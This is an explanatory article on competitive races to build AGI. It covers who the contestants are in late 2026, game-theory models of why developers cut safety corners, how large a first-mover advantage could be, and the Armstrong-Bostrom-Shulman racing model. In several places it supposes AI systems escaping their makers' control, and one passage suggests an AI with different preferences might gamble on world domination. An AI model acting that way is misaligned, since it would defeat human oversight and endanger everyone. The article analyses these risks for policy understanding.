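# Races to build AGI: why they reward cutting corners on safety, and how coordination plans can be prepared in advance

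## What an AI race is and who is in it

An AI race is a competition among companies, or among states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Competition over new technology usually gets customers better products sooner, but the worry with AI is that it also discourages safety work. Testing a system, guarding it against theft and finding out why it misbehaves all take time, and a developer that expects a large reward for finishing first has a reason to spend less time on them. If the system then causes large-scale damage, careful rivals suffer along with everyone else. Researchers study why developers might rush even if they would all prefer to be careful, and what kind of agreement among them could last.

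### What the contestants are trying to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the abilities of a well-educated adult and proposes a way to measure this. The total score is divided equally among ten broad abilities drawn from the theory behind human intelligence tests, such as reasoning, working memory, and reading and writing. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning new things. By design, the score excludes specialised economic know-how, so a system could in principle take over much of the work inside an AI company and still fall well short of 100%.

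*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not really general, and favours definitions that measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) shows how much the choice of definition matters. Under the well-educated-adult standard, the systems that researchers tested in 2025 fail however well they do in their best subjects, because the standard requires them to match such an adult in every subject. If rivals can't agree on what AGI is, they can't agree on who has it, or on when a treaty meant to start "when someone builds AGI" has come into force.

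Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Many people expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. This ranges from engineers using one model to write code for the next, to models developing improved versions of themselves on their own. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) uses the term in the second sense. Recursive self-improvement matters for racing because the developer with the better model might do faster research and so extend its lead.

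A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. California's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the term by computing power so that courts can apply it. The definition covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly useful model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. A fixed threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated, which the legislature seems to have expected, since it ordered a yearly review of the definitions.

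### Races that end and races that don't

An arms race, unlike a running race, has no finish line after which speed stops mattering. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships from the late 1890s until 1914, and each new ship affected only who was ahead at the time.

The companies racing to build AGI have not agreed on a finish line. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, remarks that they dislike the word "race" in public and lists what they might be racing for: AGI, recursive self-improvement, talent, the best models, or just the best test scores. From week to week, the contest looks more like a race to build battleships, with companies releasing one model after another and no release settling it. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to November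 18, 2026, and 44 for the year so far.

The race would still have a finish line if recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals). How likely this is remains disputed, but believing in it is enough to change behaviour. A company that expects an open-ended contest can accept falling behind for a few months because it expects to have time to catch up, while one that thinks the finish line is close does not.

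Races between companies also differ from races between states. Companies compete for customers, researchers and investors under a government that could order all of them to slow down at once. States have no such authority above them, so an agreement between them depends on each state's own ability to check compliance and punish violations. States also have tools that companies lack, such as bans on selling advanced chips to a rival.

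The two contests reinforce each other. ABC News notes that the leading American companies could in theory slow down at any time, and several of their heads called for a slower pace in September 2026, but they compete with the support of a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts".

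### The contestants in late 2026

The two states that matter most in the AI race are the United States and China. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are at the very front, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*; Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI) also build their own models. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 65 points on an index that combines many tests, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was three points behind Anthropic's on the same index, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*. China's field is much wider. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are the start-ups best known abroad, but Alibaba,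 ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the food-delivery company Meituan all have their own model families. Gul counts this spread of developers as a national strength, because no single failure would knock China out of the race. The spread would also make an agreement harder to write, because covering most of China's frontier would take more than the three signatures that would be enough for most of the American one.

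It is less clear whether China is racing to build AGI, as the Americans are. In September 2026 a senior Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), but that does not settle what the two countries are competing for. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, and talk less about AGI as a turning point in history. It names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions.

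Official documents don't settle whether China is racing to build AGI. China's 15th Five-Year Plan promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* takes the brevity of the reference as a sign that Beijing cares more about near-term applications. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite, citing Party and state documents going back to 2017. But a commenter on the LessWrong post objects that the Chinese phrase may mean only "general-purpose AI", which weakens any argument based on how often the phrase appears. Companies' statements about their own plans are probably better evidence. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model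 to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

American fear of losing does not seem to depend on how far ahead the US is. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer. Talk of China "catching up" continued even though evaluations had put Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year. She concludes that the problem has more to do with psychology than with capability.

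### Why careful developers might rush

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows how a race can go badly without anyone wanting it to. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to be careful or to rush. The numbers below are invented measures of how good each outcome is for each developer, counting everything, including profit, standing and the chance of a disaster.

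| | B is careful | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A gets one point more by rushing either way, so A doesn't have to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 2 each, when both could have had 3 by being careful.

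A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Both parties rushing is a Nash equilibrium, because if only one switched to being careful, it would drop from 2 to 1. If both are careful, either can go from 3 to 4 by rushing, so that is not an equilibrium. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because even if A fully believes B's promise to be careful, A still does best by rushing.

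The game changes if each developer comes to think that a system built in a hurry may well escape its maker's control, and so values rushing alone at 2.5 instead of 4. Against a careful rival, being careful is now worth 3 and rushing 2.5, so the best reply is to be careful. Against a rival who rushes, rushing is still worth 2 and being careful 1, so the best reply is still to rush. This game has two Nash equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both rush, and both sides prefer the first. It is called an assurance game, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare.

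Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. On average, care is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p to A, and rushing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p, so care is the better choice when p is above two-thirds. (In the prisoner's dilemma, care is worth 1 + 2p and rushing 2 + 2p, so rushing is better whatever p is.) Two-thirds is a lot of trust to place in a competitor, and that level is harder to reach with more competitors. Suppose A has five rivals, and just one of them rushing is enough to spoil the outcome for those who are careful. If A gives each rival an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only about 59%, which is below two-thirds, so A rushes.

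So the remedy depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs by enforcing a penalty on whoever rushes, and any penalty above 1 is enough. With a penalty of 1.5, a lone rusher gets 2.5 and two rushers get 0.5 each, so care is better whatever the rival does. If inspectors would catch only half the rushers, the penalty has to be above 2. In the assurance game, mutual care holds without penalties if each side has good reason to believe the other is being careful. Open books and inspections can provide that reason.

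Developers may disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose A values lone rushing at 2.5 but B still values it at 4. B rushes whatever A does, and A can work this out, so A rushes too. Convincing one side of the danger therefore doesn't stop the race by itself. Something similar may hold between the United States and China. Some engineers at China's top laboratories told Mint that an existential threat seemed distant because their models still trailed American ones. Views in China may be changing, though. According to jacquesthibs, the Communist Party's theory journal warned in November 2026 that runaway AI progress could threaten human survival, although it did not call for slowing down.

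The table also covers only a single choice. If the same two developers face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each can see what the other did, each can threaten to rush in every later round if the other rushes once. A developer that rushes first then gets 4 once and 2 in each later round, instead of 3 every round. With these payoffs, the threat is enough to keep both careful as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. An open-ended arms race meets that condition, but in a race with a finishing line, a developer who believes the next round is the last has no later punishment to fear.

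### Where the worry came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners, and strategists soon applied the game to nuclear weapons. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis compared it with the stag hunt in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" to ask when states that only want to be safe can avoid arming against each other.

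The idea of a machine worth racing for came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 he argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at all such tasks could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, though he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

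In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that each advance in automation brought such a great economic and military advantage that a ban would merely ensure that somebody else got there first. For years afterwards, only a small circle of futurists and philosophers discussed the subject. In a 2009 conference paper, "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", Carl Shulman asked whether states could handle this competition with the methods they had tried on nuclear weapons. Four years later, in "Racing to the Precipice", Shulman, Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom presented a mathematical model of a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed.

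## How large the advantage of arriving first could be

How hard a developer races depends on what it thinks it can win. People who say it is vital to reach AGI first may have any of three prizes in mind: power over other states, a great deal of money, or control over how AGI is used. A developer could win one of these without the others.

The largest claimed advantage is power over other states. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage big enough to allow "complete world domination". A country could have the best AI and the best air force without having that much power. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, people who favour racing don't usually use the term, which makes it hard to tell how large an advantage they have in mind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants democracies to use AI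 for "robust military superiority", which could mean much less than world domination.

Making a profit requires a much smaller advantage. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom explains why inventors can make money even when anyone may copy their inventions. Copying takes time and effort, so the inventor has a temporary monopoly. The inventor is also the first to know that something has become possible, and can invest accordingly. And it may own something that the invention makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that learns to reach difficult ore can profit from its own deposits even if other miners copy the method.

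It is less clear whether such profits last. In January 2025 China's DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and many people concluded that AI companies would soon catch up with one another. *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues, however, that rivals can catch up in capability without catching up economically. For example, a company that was first to sign up most large customers might keep them after its model was no longer the best.

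Control over how AGI is used means deciding who gets access, for what purposes and with what precautions. A company could have this control without an army, at least until its government took over. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence let a state overpower other states, the few people who controlled it (a company, a project leader or a part of the security services) could also overpower their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. Asking only whether America or China will win ignores who within the winning country would hold that power.

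### Bostrom's argument for a decisive advantage

Bostrom's argument depends mostly on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff, his term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In earlier technology races, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik and put a man into orbit ten months after Yuri Gagarin's flight.

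If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a rival three months behind will still be working with ordinary systems when the leader has superintelligence. If it lasts decades, researchers will change jobs, companies will publish or leak their methods, and nobody will get far ahead. Either outcome is possible if the takeoff lasts months or a few years.

The leader would also have to use its advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's book led by KatjaGrace (2014), one commenter thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities straight away. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. A third cited Bostrom's point that a government with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance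 of being destroyed would probably not take the gamble, but that an AI system with different preferences might. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world in this way, the small group that built the bomb could not have. This is a problem for any theory in which a company takes over the world, since a company starts with a much smaller share of the world's resources than the United States had in 1945.

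In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a project with a budget of $1 billion that became 10,000 times as productive would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Frontier developers now spend many times more than $1 billion, so they would need a smaller increase. A project with $100 billion would need to become 100 times as productive to match the first example. Christiano also thought governments would be more likely to seize a very rich company's assets than the reverse. He expected a decisive advantage only if AI improved very fast and took most of the world by surprise.

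Katzke and Futerman come to a similar view about states. They argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities is hard to dominate. AI might do this by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test this, but defenders do have a practical advantage, since they need only a few weapons to survive and the attacker has to find nearly all of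 them.

### How self-improvement could widen a small lead

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think that a small lead could grow. Suppose a developer is L months ahead of its only rival, and its AI systems then let it do research r times as fast as the rival. If we measure progress in months of work at the rival's pace, then after t months the leader has made rt months of progress and the rival has made t, so the lead is L + (r − 1)t. In a hypothetical case, a developer that starts three months ahead and does research five times as fast would be 3 + 4 × 6 = 27 months ahead after six months.

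They depend heavily on the rival staying slow. After three months, the rival's AI systems are as good as the leader's were at the start. If good systems are all it takes to speed up research, the rival now also works five times as fast, and the lead stops growing at 3 + 4 × 3 = 15 months of progress. The rival can now make that much progress in three months, so in calendar time it is as far behind as it was at the start.

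A lead that stays the same length in months could still be dangerous, because it covers more technological progress when technology moves faster. Kokotajlo (2019) makes roughly this argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, responding to people who expect AI to spread as industry did, with many projects close behind the leader and coalitions forming against it. If progress were five times faster, a leader three months ahead would have three months to use systems that are 15 months better than its rival's, measured at the earlier pace. It is unclear whether that would be enough to defeat a nuclear power.

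The lead would reach 27 months only if something, such as a shortage of chips, kept the rival from speeding up throughout the half-year. The lead could also grow faster than the formula implies, because r could rise above five. Better AI systems might find better training methods, design better chips or help factories produce more of them, and each of these would speed up the next round of improvement, a process I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

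Many AI researchers take seriously the possibility that AI will greatly speed up technological progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half the respondents thought it at least as likely as not that progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They were guessing about something nobody has seen, though, and knowing how to build AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects.

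### What could keep the lead small

Diminishing returns would slow the leader down. The easy improvements come first, so a developer may need more and more research for each new one. Suppose the leader's research runs five times as fast as the rival's for two months, three times as fast for the next two and twice as fast for the last two. The lead then grows by 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 months, to 17 months instead of 27. But each improvement in AI may add more research power than the next one requires, in which case progress would keep accelerating. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats this as an open question.

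Computing power is another limit. AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas, which takes chips and time however quickly the ideas come. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. A fivefold speedup therefore requires removing at least 80% of the time that research takes. If half of that time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, research can never run more than twice as fast, and the lead in the example grows to only nine months. But a shortage of chips hurts the rival too, and a leader with far more chips could run more experiments at once.

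Rivals can also imitate the leader, and matching what someone else has done is usually easier than going beyond it. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, which it can get by paying for access. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would give up the income from selling access.

Theft could wipe out most of a lead at once. In the example, the leader is 19 months ahead after four months, but most of that lead disappears if a rival steals the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. The rival would still need the chips to run the model and the skill to improve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level can stop a determined and well-funded state. AI companies are at level two or three, by most accounts, and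 no quick fix would get them to level four or five within a few months. Strict secrecy is expensive, may drive away good researchers, and can still fail. Even the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, leaked to the Soviet Union.

A leader could overcome any one of these obstacles, and some get weaker as AI improves, since AI systems could help defend a company's computers. But to get the 27 months, the leader would have to overcome all of them at the same time.

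### How large the leads are today

The leading American developers are close together. On the combined index of November 2026, the gap between Anthropic's best model and OpenAI's was one-sixth of the gap between Anthropic's and the best Chinese model. Points on the index don't translate directly into months. David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

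The gap between closed and open models also matters, because anyone can download an open model. The leader's lead over the world as a whole is therefore no bigger than its lead over the best open model. In October 2025 Epoch AI put that gap at about three months on average. This doesn't fit well with its seven-month estimate for China, since many of the best open models are Chinese, so such estimates are probably rough. They also cover only released models. A company may have better models that it uses internally, and those are the ones that would speed up its research.

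Good evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is scarcer. Rendall and colleagues think the feedback loop may already be in its early stages, because AI systems that write code have become so important in AI engineering. But programming is only part of the work. If it took up 40% of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would run about 1.7 times as fast.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved much since then, so the result is weak evidence about the speed-up today, but it is still a reason to be wary when developers estimate r by asking their own staff.

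Current leads are a matter of months, and a leader would need a large and lasting speed-up to make its lead decisive. The evidence doesn't rule out such a speed-up, but nobody has shown that one is happening.

### The case against racing to win

Some critics accept that arriving first might bring a large advantage but still think racing for it is foolish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four beliefs behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. They doubt the second and fourth.

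On the second, they suggest that no single step in AI progress may be decisive. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15, but not one at level 29. Military power also depends on having many weapons, and a smarter AI doesn't immediately produce a million drones. They add that an intelligence explosion might give the leader a big enough lead, but would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no human would have the advantage.

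They express the argument as a change in payoffs. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They then lower the value of both racing to 1 because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back. It gives the same result if the rival holds back and a better one if the rival races. They warn readers not to rely on the exact figures. Their conclusion depends on two further claims, that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

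Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all the others, the others have a strong reason to stop that country from building it. Suppose the United States starts a project to build it. China may be able to steal the results, in which case the United States doesn't get ahead. If it can't, it may attack the data centres before the project is finished. The project would be reasonably safe from attack only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the United States had got, or thought it had a good chance of winning itself. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be little reason to race against it, and hiding such a large project would be very hard. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

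A country that avoided war would still have to keep control of the superintelligence, and then prevent the people in charge of it from taking over the government. If it had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each of these three dangers, it would have only about a 50% chance of avoiding all three.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think states face an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because they value mutual restraint so highly. A government that saw less danger in racing would want to be much surer that its rival would hold back.

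A government might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, racing cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%. An agreement would make holding back the better choice only if it reduced the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10% and convinced the US government that it had done so.

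Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, add that the United States might lose. They also worry about accidental war, because neither side can count AI capability as it counts missiles, and both could go into a crisis believing they were ahead. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike might also fire them early, even if the fear was unfounded.

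### The case for staying ahead

The best-known reply comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, that dictators could use it to conquer other countries and control their own people completely, and that China could become competitive once its leaders understood what was at stake. If he is right, a democracy that holds back is relying on dictatorships to do the same. The argument doesn't require certainty about the advantage, because even a small chance of permanent dictatorship might justify a large effort to prevent it.

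Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead makes AI safer. A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous system without falling behind, but a two-month lead is too short for that. He thinks the United States should spend part of its lead on safety research during an intelligence explosion, and use its strong position to negotiate international safety rules. Others add that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and may soon need them as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too.

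Someone who wants to stay ahead can respond to the risk of theft by protecting the laboratories better, as Aschenbrenner recommends. But better security gives a rival more reason to attack instead of steal, which is the dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use its lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. His plan works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and then either accepts American terms or can be disarmed without unacceptable harm. It also requires an American government that cares enough about safety to give up some of its lead, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. Even with a lead, a government that has spent years arguing that every month counts may find it hard to slow down for six months.

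Katzke and Futerman agree with the other side that a world dominated by today's America would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. They also think the United States can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a rival would hold back if America did, and whether anyone could check. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country can ever be certain its rival will race whatever happens, and they don't say what a country should do if it were certain.

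### Why the believed prize matters most

Developers and governments have to decide whether to race without knowing how large the advantage of arriving first would be. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and counts the extra danger from racing as a loss of 5. If it believes that racing gives it a 10% chance of dominance, it expects to gain 10 and lose 5, so it races. If the true chance is 1%, the expected gain was only 1 and racing was a mistake, but the government would find this out only afterwards, if at all.

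When a government believes in the prize, its rival can't ignore that, even if the rival doesn't believe in the prize itself. The rival's companies may lose access to foreign chips, and it may face new weapons that the other side built in a hurry. It may then speed up its own work just to protect itself, and the first government will take this as proof that there was a race all along. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 2025 they didn't think a race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were free to download. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about China in 2026, and say talk of a race comes mostly from the United States, much of it from technology companies with an interest in avoiding regulation.

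Some people in the industry sincerely believe that arriving first would bring a large advantage. An article by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes conversations in San Francisco with people who expected AI to solve climate change and insisted that Beijing wants Taiwan for its chip factories. Beijing's claim to the island long predates concern about AI chips. The writer found these views easier to understand after learning the term "decisive strategic advantage".

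The Manhattan Project began in much the same way, with many of its scientists joining because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that there was no German bomb to race against, but almost everyone else stayed and finished the work.

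## How a race lowers safety: the basic model

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer can only be careful or rush. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead let each team choose how careful to be, and asked what would make teams give up more safety for speed. The mathematics can be followed by hand, and several later models build on theirs.

### The rules of the race

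In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could go if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random and independent across teams, and every value between 0 and a maximum μ (mu) is equally likely.

Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

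For example, if team A has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.7, it scores 0.2. Team B, with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.3, scores 0.3 and wins. The chance of disaster is then 70%, compared with 30% if A had won.

The maximum capability μ determines how much taking risks can help a team win. Going from no precautions to complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 1, the best possible team taking every precaution only ties with the worst possible team taking none. If μ is 10, one point rarely changes the result, and capability mostly decides who wins.

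### How the prize enters the model

A team gets 1 if it builds a working system, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working system. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

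Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, point out that enmity can be high for two reasons. The rivals may already be enemies, as the United States and Germany were when American scientists began work on the atomic bomb. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks if Britain had been the only other country building one. Or losing the race may do a lot of harm, even if the rivals don't hate each other. Even bitter rivals don't take wild risks to be first with a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm.

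The value of e is what a team loses if a rival wins, divided by what it loses if there is a disaster. If a company values winning at 100, a rival's win at 60 and a disaster at 0, it loses 40 if the rival wins and 100 if there is a disaster, so e is 0.4. If it then comes to believe that the winner will take nearly everything, and lowers the value of a rival's win to 10, e rises to 0.9. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage therefore makes a race more dangerous in the model, even between companies on friendly terms.

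Enmity (e) depends on the gap between winning and losing, relative to the gap between winning and disaster. A bigger prize therefore doesn't raise enmity if the losers' share grows in proportion. If winning is worth 1,000, losing 600 and disaster 0, e is still 0.4.

### When teams don't know how strong they are

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what money and people they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

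Because every team is in the same position, we can look for an equilibrium in which all of them choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find it by considering what happens if one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

The cut helps only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. The team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains εes/μ on average.

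But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. This costs it ε/n on average. The remaining effects are of order ε², small enough to ignore. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, all teams choose complete safety.

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, and suppose both start at a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so it makes the cut. Its rival does the same, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain has fallen to 0.005 and equals the loss. The gain shrinks as safety falls because winning is worth less when the winning system is more likely to fail.

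The number of teams affects only the downside of cutting corners on safety. A team with one rival has a 50% chance of building the system itself, so it has to worry about how safe that system would be. With nine rivals, that chance falls to 10%, and the other 90% of the time the team's precautions make no difference.

In equilibrium, cutting corners on safety adds danger and gains the teams nothing, because it doesn't change who wins. Every team gives up the same amount of safety, so the most capable team still finishes first, as it would have if everyone had been careful. The same is true when teams know more about their capabilities.

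### When each team knows only its own strength

A team that knows its own capability, x, can choose its safety level accordingly. A strong team will probably win, so it has more reason to make sure its system is safe. A weak team can win only if its rivals are weak too, and a small cut in safety raises its chances by a relatively large amount.

With two teams, the solution takes only a few lines. Suppose each team's safety level is some fraction k of its capability, so that a team with capability x scores (1 − k)x. Scores are then closer together than capabilities are, and a cut of ε in safety lets a team overtake any rival up to ε/(1 − k) stronger. Its chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − k)μ), and each extra win is worth e times its safety level, kx. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability x/μ, and now runs an extra risk of ε when it does. Setting the gain equal to the cost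 gives ek = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e). For n teams, the result is:

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. If μ is 1, even the strongest possible team is no more careful than every team was when no team had any information. This is because its rivals' scores are now closer together, so a smaller cut in safety is enough for one team to overtake another.

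### When everyone knows everyone's strength

If all capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. The second team can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the second team therefore gets at most s − Δ by overtaking, and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which means that s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt its rival:

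s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If the leader is 0.3 ahead and e is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, it can raise its safety level to 0.6. The second team would then have to lower its own to 0.3 to draw level. Its expected payoff would be 0.3 whether it won at that level or lost, so it has nothing to gain from overtaking.

This fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a long lead has time to be careful. But in the model, the leader's only use for its lead is to be safer, because winning by a large margin is worth no more than winning by a small one. A real company might prefer to turn its lead into profit, and a real government might want to get further ahead.

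### The risks in numbers

The chance of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all possible values of the winner's capability, or of its lead. With no information, it is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

When teams know only their own capability, the risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

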